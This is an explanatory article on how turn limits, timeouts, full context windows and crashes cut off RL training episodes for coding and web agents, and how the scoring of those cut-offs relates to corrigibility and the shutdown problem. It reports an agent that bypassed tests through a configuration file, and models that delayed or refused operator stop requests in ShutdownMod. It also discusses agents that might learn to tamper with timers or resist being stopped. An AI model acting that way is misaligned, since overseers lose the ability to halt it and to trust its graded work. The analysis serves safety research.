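# Step limits, timeouts and full context windows as interruptions in the training of AI agents

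## How coding and web agents are trained, and what counts as an interruption

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its output as actions, such as running a command or clicking a link. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts take place in sandboxes, which are isolated computers or browsers where mistakes do little damage. Sandboxes cost money and an agent can go on working indefinitely, so developers automatically end an attempt when the agent has taken too many steps, used too much time, or filled the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Some attempts also end because a machine crashes.

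An attempt cut off by a step limit, a timeout or a full context window often earns no reward. Training may therefore contain many interruptions that deprive the agent of reward, and AI safety researchers have worried for years about agents that have a reason to avoid interruption. Whether these interruptions are relevant to that concern depends on the details of training, so it helps to follow a single attempt, or *episode*, from start to finish.

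### One software-repair episode

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in open-source Python projects. The paper includes the full text of one task, which concerns a bug that a user found in DeepChem, a library for machine learning in chemistry. The user's script creates a dataset of ten rows, drops the first row and writes the other nine back, but the dataset's reported size is still ten instead of nine.

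The episode starts when the agent receives this report and a copy of the code from before the fix. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) lists the available tools: ordinary shell commands, an editor, some search and navigation commands, and a command called `submit`. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and exactly one command, the surrounding program runs the command in the sandbox, and the output goes into the model's context for the next turn. The prompt recommends reproducing the error first. On the DeepChem task, a sensible agent would run the user's script, see the ten, look for the code that computes the size, change it, and run the script again. The known fix adds only one line, but finding where to add such a line can take many turns.

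`submit` takes no arguments and ends the episode, after which grading begins. A test hidden from the agent repeats the user's scenario and checks that the size is nine. The reward is 1 if the agent's patch (the set of changes it made to the code) passes and 0 if it doesn't. The agent gets no reward for only reproducing the bug or opening the right file. A score given once at the end for whether the task was solved is an *outcome reward*. Golubev and colleagues also penalized long episodes, which is a separate choice.

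*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the same sequence at industrial scale. At Amazon, it supported 122 training runs of coding agents, which used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. The trainer applies the agent's patch in a second sandbox and runs the tests there, so that leftovers from the agent's session don't affect the grade. It also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. If the grading system fails in a way the trainer recognises, it tries again instead of recording a zero.

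### How a reward changes the model

A reward of 1 or 0 does nothing to the model directly. What changes the model is a comparison with other episodes on the same task. Golubev and colleagues let the model attempt each task ten times. The average reward of the ten attempts is the *baseline*, and an episode's *advantage* is its reward minus that baseline. They then divide by the standard deviation of the ten rewards, which gives

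A = (R − R̄) / σ

where R is the episode's reward, R̄ the average and σ the standard deviation.

Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed. The baseline is 0.3, so each success has an advantage of +0.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.3 (about +1.5 and −0.65 after the division). The algorithm then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successes and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failures. Everything the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a clever search in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure. Golubev and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of the method.

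So a reward of 0 counts against an episode whenever another attempt at the task succeeded, and it counts most on tasks that the agent usually solves. If nine of ten attempts succeed, the one failure has an advantage of −0.9 before scaling, compared with −0.1 for each failure if nine of ten fail. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Web agents go through the same loop, using a browser instead of a terminal. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on live websites. At each turn, the model receives a screenshot, the page's address and a short report of what its last action did. It responds with one or more of thirteen browser actions, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The action `done` carries the final answer and is the only way to end an episode successfully. Unit tests can't check most tasks on the open web,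 so a second model judges success or failure from the task, the answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions. Attempts are compared in groups of five. Episodes that run out of steps automatically score zero without being judged.

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) offers nearly 300,000 web tasks with a similar setup, in which an episode lasts until the agent answers or reaches the step limit. For both coding and web agents, according to *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), an external checker typically gives a reward of 0 or 1 when the episode ends, and every earlier step earns zero.

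### Cut-offs and stop requests

An *interruption* is anything other than the agent's own choice to stop that ends its work before the work is finished. Calling `submit` or `done` is never an interruption, even if the agent does it far too early. A command that times out and returns an error is not one either, since the episode continues. A turn limit that ends the DeepChem episode while the agent is still searching is an interruption, and so is a server crash.

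An agent that has written a correct fix but hits the limit during one last check, before submitting it, is hard to classify. The training of Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an openly released coding agent, grouped this case with the other unfinished episodes so that only patches the agent deliberately submitted would earn reward. That seems right, because the agent still intended to do more.

Interruptions here include cut-offs and stop requests. A *cut-off* occurs when a limit or a failure ends the agent's run. A *stop request* is an instruction or action by a person or overseer meant to halt the agent.

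| | Cut-off | Stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | A counter, a clock or a failing machine | A person or an overseer |
| Does the agent get notice? | Often not | Usually, since the request arrives as a message |
| Can the agent affect it? | It can finish sooner, but it cannot refuse | It can comply, delay, refuse or try to prevent the request |
| What happens to reward? | Often the episode gets 0 | That depends on the developer; in a test of a finished model, nothing |

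The difference between a turn limit and a request to stop is partly mechanical. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that a model's output becomes an action only when the surrounding program executes it. That program enforces a turn limit regardless of what the model would have written next. A request to stop goes to the model, and is "only another consideration the model weighs". An operator can also kill the process, which works much like an automatic cut-off except that a person triggers it.

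Interruptions differ in how much notice the agent gets. The DeepChem agent was trained with a limit of 40 turns, later raised to 80, but the system prompt printed by Golubev and colleagues mentions neither number. In *ShutdownMod*, by contrast, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions to test the agent. The agent reads the request, can check a digital signature to confirm that it comes from the trusted operator, and can then stop, postpone the stop or refuse it.

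An agent cannot change its turn limit, but it can influence whether it reaches it. In Yang and colleagues' training run, the average number of steps per episode fell from 14.0 to 8.9. This is weak evidence about the effect of the limit, since an agent that gets better at using websites would need fewer steps anyway. An agent usually has no influence over a crash, unless its own commands exhausted the machine's resources.

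When a run is cut off and receives zero reward, it enters the group comparison like any other failure. Biyani and colleagues, by contrast, tested finished models without updating them afterwards, so the models' responses to stop requests came from earlier training. If cut-offs in training affect how agents respond to people, the effect must generalize from being cut off to being asked to stop.

Agents sometimes mistake an order to stop for a deadline. One of the requests in *ShutdownMod* states that token usage has reached 95% of the budget and orders an immediate stop. In one case, the model Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such misreadings made up 4.2% of the non-compliant responses on one set of coding tasks and under 1% on the other two.

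### Why designers want agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption

The disposition to accept correction, interruption and shutdown is usually called *corrigibility*. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The agent must also avoid manipulating or deceiving them, tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons (or at least report the damage), and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

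Their argument for why this is difficult assumes only that the agent maximises some score. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, a shutdown is worth 0, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 on average. If the agent can disable the button by losing 0.1 in work, disabling it is worth 0.9. The agent therefore disables the button even if it has no fear of shutdown, because a shutdown would prevent it from getting the reward.

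Rewarding the agent for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If a shutdown is worth 2, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately cause harm to make that happen. In their simple model, the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent a shutdown when shutting down and continuing are worth the same, but they found no design that met all their requirements.

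Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, therefore ask for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to turn it off.

If an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a training episode and 0 for being cut off, the rewards are the same as in the button example, so it is worth asking what agents learn from cut-offs.

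### Three possible effects, and the case for calling a limit a deadline

Agents might learn to hurry, skipping checks or submitting fixes before testing them, because long episodes tend to get no reward. They might also learn to avoid the limits themselves, for instance by keeping long outputs out of the context window, moving a slow job into the background, or tampering with a timer. Some of this is good engineering, but tampering with a timer is not. Most seriously, agents might learn to resist being stopped, and delay or refuse when a person asks them to halt. Evidence for one of these effects is only weak evidence for the others, since an agent could rush every task and still stop immediately when asked.

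Limits arguably have nothing to do with interruption in the safety sense. A student who learns to watch the clock in an exam has not learned to defy the examiner. Leike and colleagues seem to treat limits as an ordinary feature of the task. All their test environments end an episode after at most 100 steps, and they subtract a point for each step "to encourage finishing the episode sooner rather than later". They treat interruption as a safety problem only in one environment, where a cell of the grid may freeze the agent for the rest of the episode.

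Low scores for cut-offs can also be fair. Golubev and colleagues found that their overlong episodes often came from an agent stuck in a loop, which is worth discouraging. The agent gets no turn after a cut-off, so training can reinforce what it did before the stop but can't reward or punish a reaction to it.

The problem with this view is that the learning algorithm doesn't receive the designers' distinction between task and interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it in. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5. Because the robot learns from the shutdowns as part of the task, it has a reason to stay indoors, although nobody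 meant to teach it that.

A reward of 0 after a cut-off doesn't indicate its cause either. With a turn limit this may be harmless, since the developers do want the work done within the limit. The effect on stop requests depends on what the agent learned from the cut-off. An agent that learned to keep an episode going until it can collect the reward has a reason to change how it responds when a person asks it to stop, while one that learned to plan its work around a known number of turns has no obvious reason to.

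## Which limits end a training episode, and how often

Training systems end episodes early, or discard their results, in at least eight ways, and the agent can anticipate fewer than half of them. An agent can plan around a limit only if it can tell that the limit is close and can act in response.

| Kind | What triggers it | Can the agent see it coming? | Do its actions change the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|
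| Turn limit | The agent has taken the maximum number of actions | Yes, by counting turns, if it knows the maximum | Yes, it can submit sooner |
| Context exhaustion | The text of the episode fills the context window or uses up the token allowance | Roughly, from the length of the text so far | Yes, through shorter reasoning and smaller command outputs |
| Tool timeout | A single command runs too long | Often, since some commands are obviously slow | Yes |
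| Episode timeout | The whole episode has run too long by the clock | Mostly not | Partly, but busy servers use up time too |
| Time limit on the final tests | The tests run too long after the agent has submitted | No | A little, since slow or hanging code makes it likelier |
| Infrastructure failure | A sandbox, container or server crashes or fails to start | No | Rarely, unless its own commands overload the machine |
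| Early termination of slow episodes | Most other attempts at the task have ended and this one has passed a time threshold | No | Partly, depending on how fast the other attempts were |
| Discarding at a weight update | The trainer loads new model weights while the episode is still running | No | Only in that shorter episodes are less exposed |

The time limit on the final tests starts only after the agent has stopped working, so, like a tool timeout, it is not strictly a cut-off. Both still matter, because a hung command uses up time needed for the rest of the episode, and a correct fix can fail if its tests run out of time.

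### Turns and tokens

The turn limit is the easiest to anticipate, at least for an agent that knows what it is. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained bug-fixing agents with a limit of 150 turns. Their system adds the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining to the result of every action. The DeepChem agent could also count its turns, but it didn't know the limit.

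Knowing the turn limit helps less if it changes during training. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that searches the web and inspects images. They allowed 25 turns of tool use per episode for the first five training steps (rounds of collecting episodes and updating the model), 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten, because a weak model given many turns mostly produced long failures that used a lot of compute. When Golubev and colleagues doubled their turn limit for the second stage of training, they also doubled the context length, from 65,000 tokens to 131,000.

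Limits can also differ between training and evaluation. The coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) had 60 turns and 65,536 tokens per episode in training, but 150 turns and 131,072 tokens in evaluation. Training requires several attempts at every task, and the tighter limits reduce the compute needed to collect them. An agent that had learned to pace itself for 60 turns would be using the wrong pace in an evaluation that allows 150.

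Context exhaustion is harder to predict, because the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output all take up space. Printing one large file can take up as much space as many turns of work. Some systems therefore shorten what the agent reads. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair simulation code for plasma physics and ocean chemistry, and truncated the output of each command to 4,096 bytes. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained web research agents and removed the links from every page, because a single link can become a very long string of tokens.

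Which limit an agent reaches first depends on how many tokens it uses per turn. *SWE-Master* allows 150 turns and 108K tokens, or about 720 tokens per turn, so an agent that averages more than that runs out of tokens first.

Something similar happened in *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model on several kinds of task at once. *MACO-RL* allowed 150 turns and about 98,000 tokens for tasks that ask for a whole new software feature. Early in one run, episodes on these tasks averaged 77 turns and 85,000 tokens, or about 1,100 tokens per turn, a rate that would use up the tokens around turn 90. After about 200 training steps, the agent used fewer tokens per turn. Episodes then averaged 111 turns and 81,000 tokens, a rate that would use up the tokens around turn 135. The token limit therefore mattered much more than the turn limit for a typical episode, because the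 tokens would run out before turn 150.

### Clocks

The agent's context shows how much text has accumulated, but usually not how much time has passed. An agent with a shell can run `date`, but this helps only if it also knows the episode's start time and time limit.

Whether an episode times out also depends on how busy the cluster is, so the same sequence of actions could finish in one run and time out in another. *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, NVIDIA's guide to the coding part of Nemotron 3 Super's training, sets limits of 200 turns and 3,600 seconds, with up to 768 agents running at once. An agent that used every turn would have an average of 18 seconds for each, including the model's reasoning and the command. Geng and colleagues allow 2,700 seconds for 50 turns, an average of 54 seconds each, but one of their episodes may involve rebuilding a Fortran program and running a full simulation.

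Agents have more control over tool timeouts. Zhang and colleagues stop any command after 300 seconds, so twelve hung commands would use up an episode, which lasts an hour. In their terminal tasks, the agent states how many seconds to wait after each command and is instructed to check repeatedly on long-running ones, so it can start a slow job and come back to it.

The final tests have a separate time limit. Geng and colleagues allow 900 seconds. Zhang and colleagues allow 600 seconds for bug fixes in training, but 1,800 when they evaluate the finished model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. A fix whose tests take fifteen minutes would therefore fail in their training but could pass in their evaluation. The agent can't respond to a timeout at this stage, although its code may have made the tests slow.

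### Crashes, stragglers and weight updates

Song and colleagues found that containers occasionally failed to start because of hardware or storage problems unrelated to the agent.

Agents can cause crashes too. In NVIDIA's setup, containers share the host machine's memory, so one program that uses too much can endanger other episodes and even the training process. A watchdog kills such programs, and a filter blocks commands such as `killall` that could shut down the training software on the same machine.

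Other episodes end because of the trainer's schedule. The group comparison needs a result for every attempt at a task, so one slow attempt holds up the rest. Zhang and colleagues run eight attempts per task. Once at least 80% of them have finished, the system lowers the time limit for the rest from 3,600 seconds to 2,400. Seven of the eight must finish to reach 80%, so the rule affects only the last attempt still running. Whether an agent loses its final twenty minutes depends on how quickly the seven other copies finished, which it cannot observe. The rule covers their coding and terminal tasks but not their office tasks.

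Weight updates also interrupt episodes. In many training systems, including this one, some machines run episodes while others update the model, and the system periodically copies the new weights to the machines running episodes. Zhang and colleagues copy the weights after every two or three updates. Each time, their system discards all unfinished episodes instead of continuing them with the new weights.

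A weight update can interrupt an episode whatever the agent does, but it is more likely to interrupt a long one. If an episode starts at a random moment, the chance that it is unfinished at the next update is roughly its length divided by the time between updates. If new weights arrived every hour, they would interrupt a ten-minute episode one time in six and a forty-minute episode two times in three. Discarding interrupted episodes therefore shifts the training data towards short ones, even though a discarded episode carries no penalty.

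Other rules end an episode when the agent makes a specific mistake. Zeng and colleagues end it as soon as the agent writes a tool call in an invalid format. They had first tried returning an error message and letting the agent continue, but with their smaller model, training collapsed into repeated invalid calls after about 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues adopted a similar rule for office tasks after training collapsed several times. In one collapse, the system was rejecting calls in 94.3% of the agent's turns. Cutting the limits for those tasks from 150 turns to 50 and from 128K tokens to 64K had not prevented another collapse.

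Developers can also stop a whole job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a slower mechanism. Software scans a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and the run stops if staff cannot clear a flag within 30 minutes.

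A halt like this would interrupt every unfinished episode in a training job at once, and its effect on the model would depend on how the trainer handled those episodes. If the trainer discarded them, as at a weight update, the model would learn nothing from the halt. If the trainer scored them as zero, a person's decision to stop the job would count against whatever the agents were doing at the time.

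### The limits in published training recipes

Turn limits range from 8 to 200. Where a recipe changed a limit during training, the table gives the values in order.

| Recipe | Agent's work | Limits on one training episode |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Fixing bugs | 150 turns; 108K tokens; 5,400 seconds |
| NVIDIA | Fixing bugs | 200 turns; 196,608 tokens; 3,600 seconds |
| Golubev and colleagues | Fixing bugs | 40, then 80 turns; 65K, then 131K tokens |
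| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* | Fixing bugs | 60 turns; 65,536 tokens |
| Geng and colleagues | Repairing scientific code | 50 turns; 65,536 tokens; 2,700 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding and terminal tasks | Fixing bugs, adding features, running servers | 150 turns; 128K, then 96K tokens; 3,600 seconds, or 2,400 for the last attempt in a group |
| Zhang and colleagues, office tasks | Handling email, calendars and documents | 150, then 50 turns; 128K, then 64K tokens; 3,600 seconds |
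| Zeng and colleagues | Web research | 8 turns; 4,096 tokens |
| Tang and colleagues | Web research with images | 25, then 50, then 75 turns; 128K tokens |

The token figures are not strictly comparable. For example, NVIDIA's covers the whole sequence, while those of Geng, Zeng and Zhang and their colleagues exclude the initial prompt, which has its own token limit.

### How often episodes reach the limits

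Figures for how often episodes hit a limit are harder to find than the limits themselves. NVIDIA's guide gives no such figures, and Zhang and colleagues document every timeout to the second but don't report what share of their episodes hit one.

Song and colleagues report that early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of their episodes ran out of turns or tokens. The agents tended to get stuck writing and revising their own tests without submitting. When the researchers later ran the hidden tests on the code from these episodes, 24.3% of it already solved the task. Multiplying the two figures suggests that roughly one in twenty of all episodes ended with a correct fix that the agent had not submitted. The other three-quarters of the cut-off episodes had no working fix, though some might have reached one with more time.

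For Zeng and colleagues' web research agents, 10 to 15% of episodes ended without a valid answer because they exceeded the turn or token limit. This share is lower than in *SWE-Master*, even though the agents had only eight turns, presumably because looking up a fact takes fewer actions than repairing a program.

Geng and colleagues tracked the rate over the course of training, on two sets of repair tasks:

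| Run | Share cut off at the start | Share cut off at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma physics code | 39.5% | 6.6% |
| Ocean chemistry code | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| A separate run that also trained on cut-off episodes | 29% | 39% |

The first two runs used loss masking, which leaves cut-off episodes out of the update. On the plasma physics tasks, the average episode shrank from 34.7 turns to 24.5, while the amount of text per turn stayed about the same and rewards went up. So the agent seems to have finished its repairs sooner. But the instructions were unusually specific, naming the file and line of each bug, and agents that have to search for the bug may not speed up as much.

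In the third run, the average episode grew from 34.9 turns to 49.5, with a limit of 50. If that average is right, even the 61% of episodes that counted as complete must have averaged about 49 turns. Nearly every episode would then have reached the limit or come close to it, so the figure of 39% understates how much the limit constrained the run.

Training often makes episodes longer. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the average bug-fixing episode grew from 47 turns to 62. Song and colleagues also saw the number of turns rise during training, and in evaluation their finished agent used an average of 111 turns out of 150. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents set up the training of other models, found the same tendency under a time limit. With a limit of 600 seconds, the untrained model never timed out, while most of the trained versions timed out between 4 and 22 times.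 An agent that learns to check its work more carefully will reach a fixed limit more often unless it also learns when to stop checking.

Developers can offset longer episodes by raising the limit. Tang and colleagues raised theirs from 25 turns to 75 during training, while the average number of tool calls per episode rose from 14.3 to 21.7. The average episode therefore went from using more than half of its allowance to less than a third.

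Raising one limit can lead agents to hit another, though. In *JevSpawn* (2026), allowing 108 rounds instead of 36 on the sliding-tile game 2048 raised the average score from 315 to 1,102 when there was no deadline. With a 300-second deadline, 85% of attempts with the 108-round limit timed out, and the average score was 125.

A badly chosen limit can also stop learning altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model on a small arithmetic puzzle with a cap of 256 tokens per answer. The cap cut off every attempt, so all of them failed and the model had nothing to learn from. A cap of 1,024 tokens cut off about 3% of attempts. The puzzle was not an agent task, but the result shows how much the cut-off rate depends on the cap and how little it may reveal about the model.

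### What the published rates leave out

The training rates from Song, Zeng and Geng and their colleagues cover only episodes that reached a turn or token limit. They exclude timeouts, crashes and episodes lost at weight updates, so the total share of interrupted episodes is probably higher.

The definitions differ in smaller ways too. *Training the Whole Agent* counts an episode as cut off if it passes the turn limit or the context limit, but treats a submission on the last turn as complete. The rate that *FC-SWE* (2026) logs for its coding agent covers only episodes that reach the token budget, so it would leave out an episode that used up its 100 permitted interactions first.

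For clock limits, the best figures come from tests of finished models. Geng and colleagues gave fifteen models one hour for each of 85 hard scientific coding tasks. A Qwen model ran out of time in 37.3% of its attempts and a MiniMax model in 31.6%, while Anthropic's Haiku never did. Haiku usually stopped early, averaging under eight minutes per failed attempt, and was no better at the tasks. A low timeout rate can therefore mean that an agent is efficient or that it stops too soon.

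Infrastructure failures are the least visible, partly because evaluators deliberately leave them out. One example is DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks from Datacurve (not Together AI's model of the same name). Epoch AI explains that timeouts and full context windows count as failures on the benchmark, while infrastructure errors are excluded from the score.

The available figures vary widely. When Zhang and colleagues screened their bug-fixing tasks before training, execution errors ruled out 114 of 4,886 tasks in the first batch (about 2%) and 7 of 3,020 in the second (about 0.2%). In a *Singularity-Bench* training run set up by the model MiniMax M3, a mismatch in how the servers identified themselves made the automatic health checks cancel 224 of 455 attempts (about 49%). MiniMax M3 then trained on 72 episodes, including 26 cancelled attempts that it had labelled with a reward of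 zero.

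## How cut-off episodes are scored, and what that teaches

When a limit cuts off an episode, the developers must choose the episode's reward. In published recipes, this ranges from a penalty much larger than the one for a wrong answer to 80% of the credit for a right one. The choice determines whether agents have any reason to avoid cut-offs.

### The rules in use

The simplest rule is to give a cut-off episode zero reward. Yang and colleagues use it for their web agents, and Zhang and colleagues use it for office tasks. They reason that these tasks rarely take long, so an agent that runs out may have been repeating tool calls or writing invalid ones. But a wrong answer also earns zero, so an agent near its limit loses nothing by submitting an untested patch and gains if the patch works. Golubev and colleagues observe that a pass-or-fail reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any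 cost", even when it probably hasn't solved the task.

Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows with the length of the episode. The first ten turns are free. After that, an episode of n turns with a limit of T turns scores

R = (1 if solved, otherwise 0) − (n − 10) / (T − 10)

With a limit of 40 turns, each extra turn lowers the score by one thirtieth of a point. A correct fix scores 0.5 if submitted at turn 25 and 0 if submitted on the last turn, which is also the score for a wrong fix submitted at turn 9. An episode that reaches the limit without solving the task scores −1.

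This penalty depends on an episode's length, and being cut off adds very little to it. A wrong fix submitted on the last turn also scores −1, so an agent already at turn 39 has about the same reason to submit as it would under zero reward. The extra pressure comes earlier, around turn 15 or 20, when the agent could still avoid most of the penalty by stopping. When Golubev and colleagues doubled the limit to 80 turns, they left the threshold at ten, so the penalty per turn fell to one seventieth of a point. Episodes then became significantly longer, and more of them ended with a `submit` command.

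Loss masking neither raises nor lowers the probability of anything the agent wrote in a cut-off episode. Together AI traces the idea to DAPO, a 2025 training method whose "overlong filtering" leaves episodes out of the loss if they reach the maximum context length. For DeepSWE, Together AI extended masking to episodes that reach the turn limit or a 20-minute timeout. A submitted patch whose tests take more than five minutes still gets a reward of 0.

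A masked episode can still affect the rest of its group, because the baseline is an average of the group's scores. Geng and colleagues score the episode as zero and include it in the average. Zeng and colleagues also include it, but with a score of −0.2, the same score their agents get for a wrong answer in an invalid format. A trainer can instead leave the episode out of the average. Together AI doesn't specify in its description of DeepSWE which approach it used.

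Under forced submission, the trainer grades whatever is in the sandbox when the limit arrives. Song and colleagues run the hidden tests on the unfinished code and multiply the result by 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 0.8 for coding and terminal tasks. The discount gives the agent a reason to submit its work deliberately. If an agent expects to run out before it can submit again, it should continue only if the extra work would make the patch at least twice as likely to be correct with a multiplier of 0.5, or raise that chance to at least 1.25 times as high with 0.8.

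Zhang and colleagues combine several of these rules. In this table, r is the agent's grade from the task's own checks.

| How the episode ended | Tasks | Reward | Does it count in the baseline and the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished | All | r | Yes |
| It ran out of turns, tokens or time | Office | 0 | Yes |
| It ran out of turns, tokens or time | Coding and terminal | 0.8r | Yes |
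| Infrastructure failure | All | 0 | No |

Zhang and colleagues exclude infrastructure failures from the update so that the agent isn't penalized for a broken server. They also exclude them from the baseline, which is the group's average score, because an undeserved zero would lower it and make every other episode look better than it was. If three attempts pass, four fail and one crashes, counting the crash as a zero gives a baseline of 0.375 and an advantage of +0.625 for each success. Excluding the crash raises the baseline to about 0.43 and reduces that advantage to about +0.57. Song and colleagues also exclude episodes whose container failed to start.

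The two kinds of ending aren't always distinct. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat a timeout as the agent exceeding its budget even if a busy cluster caused it.

When an episode is cut off, none of these recipes bootstraps by crediting the agent with an estimate of the further reward it would have received.

### The same eight attempts under each rule

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the DeepChem bug. Three submit a fix that passes the hidden test, and three submit a fix that fails. The other two hit the turn limit without submitting, though one has a correct patch in its sandbox. The table shows each attempt's advantage, not divided by the standard deviation. The values for the length penalty apply if the six finished attempts took no more than ten turns and an unsubmitted patch earns nothing.

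| Rule | Finished, passed | Finished, failed | Cut off, correct patch | Cut off, no correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Masking, zeros kept in the baseline | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking, cut-offs removed from the baseline | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forced submission at 0.5 | +0.5625 | −0.4375 | +0.0625 | −0.4375 |
| Forced submission at 0.8 | +0.525 | −0.475 | +0.325 | −0.475 |
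| Growing length penalty | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 | −1.125 |

If cut-off attempts get zero reward, the average is 3/8, or 0.375. The attempt that wrote a correct patch but didn't submit it gets the same −0.375 as the attempts that submitted a wrong one. Training therefore discourages its only real mistake, the failure to submit, along with the search that found the bug and the edit that fixed it.

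Under the length penalty, the two cut-offs score −1 each, and the average falls to (3 − 2)/8, or 0.125. A wrong submission now has an advantage of −0.125, while a cut-off has −1.125, nine times as much. For this group, the update discourages long episodes far more than bad patches. Golubev and colleagues also divide the advantages by the standard deviation (about 0.78 here), which changes their size but not their signs.

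If forced submission gives the correct but unsubmitted patch 0.5, the average rises to 3.5/8, or 0.4375. The patch's advantage is then +0.0625, so training barely changes the behaviour that led to it. The sign of the advantage depends on how often the agent solves the task. If six attempts had passed, one had failed and one had been cut off with a correct patch, the average would be 6.5/8, or about 0.81, and the unsubmitted patch's advantage would be about −0.31. The rule therefore discourages failing to submit on tasks the agent usually solves. On harder tasks, where correct patches are rare, it reinforces the work that produced the patch. This seems sensible, though it may not be intended.

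Zhang, Song and their colleagues compare each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts in its group. With eight attempts, each advantage is 8/7 as large as it would be against the average of the whole group, and its sign is the same.

### Masking is not neutral

Despite the zeros in the masking rows, this rule can affect how often cut-offs happen. The algorithm still trains on the episodes that finish, and when it makes finished failures less likely, it makes everything else more likely, including running out of steps, time or context.

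Let U be 1 if an episode finishes and 0 if a limit cuts it off. Let S be 1 if the episode finishes *and* solves the task, and 0 otherwise. Let b be the baseline, and let P(U) and P(S) be the probabilities that U and S equal 1 under the current model. ∇ is the change in the model's weights that increases a quantity fastest.

For each episode, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π, which makes that episode more likely, multiplied by the episode's advantage. With masking, the multiplier is U(S − b). It equals 1 − b for a success, −b for a finished failure and 0 for a cut-off. A solved episode is always a finished one, so US is the same as S, and the multiplier simplifies to S − bU. On average, the update is then

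E[(S − bU) ∇ log π] = ∇P(S) − b ∇P(U)

This uses the standard identity that the average of a 0-or-1 quantity times ∇ log π equals the gradient of the probability that the quantity is 1.

Suppose the trainer masks nothing and gives a reward of 1 for a solved episode, 0 for a finished failure and the baseline b for a cut-off. The expected reward is P(S) + b(1 − P(U)), where P(S) is the probability that an episode is solved and P(U) is the probability that it finishes without being cut off. If b is held fixed, the gradient is ∇P(S) − b ∇P(U). Masking cut-offs gives the same expected gradient, so it has the same expected effect as giving each one a reward of b.

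In the group of eight, the baseline is 0.375 with the zeros kept in. If an agent's patch has a 20% chance of passing, submitting it would earn 0.2 on average, while running out of turns would earn the equivalent of 0.375. Running out is better whenever the patch's chance of passing is below the baseline. On a task the agent solves 90% of the time, even a patch with an 80% chance of passing is worth less than a cut-off. On a task it almost never solves, the baseline is close to zero, so masking works much like zero reward. The distortion is therefore largest on easy tasks, though an agent is also least likely to run out of turns on those.

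An agent trained with masking thus has no general incentive to avoid the limit, and it has a mild incentive to reach it when its work is going badly. This is the opposite of the worry that agents will avoid interruption. Golubev and colleagues want agents to recognise when not to submit. Masking encourages this, but only if the agent uses up its entire budget first.

The equivalence is exact if the episodes come from the model that the trainer is updating, the algorithm doesn't clip the update, and b doesn't depend on the episode in question. Tang and colleagues point out that the average of the other attempts meets the last condition, and that subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged when nothing is masked. Using a group average that includes the episode itself only shrinks the update by a constant factor (7/8 for a group of eight).

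Real training runs only roughly meet the derivation's other conditions. Zhang and colleagues train on episodes from slightly older versions of the model, and most of these recipes use clipping, which removes the gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set range in one update. The derivation also assumes that every token carries the same weight, but Zeng and colleagues average over the tokens in each episode, so a token in a long episode counts for less. These differences probably change the size of the effect, but there is no obvious reason they would eliminate it.

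It also matters whether the cut-offs stay in the baseline. Let q be the success rate among finished episodes, so that P(S) = q P(U). Substituting the average value of b gives a different expected update for each rule:

| Rule | Average baseline | Expected update |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Has no effect on the expected update | P(U) ∇q + q ∇P(U) |
| Masking, zeros kept in the baseline | P(S) | P(U) ∇q + q (1 − P(U)) ∇P(U) |
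| Masking, cut-offs removed from the baseline | q | P(U) ∇q |

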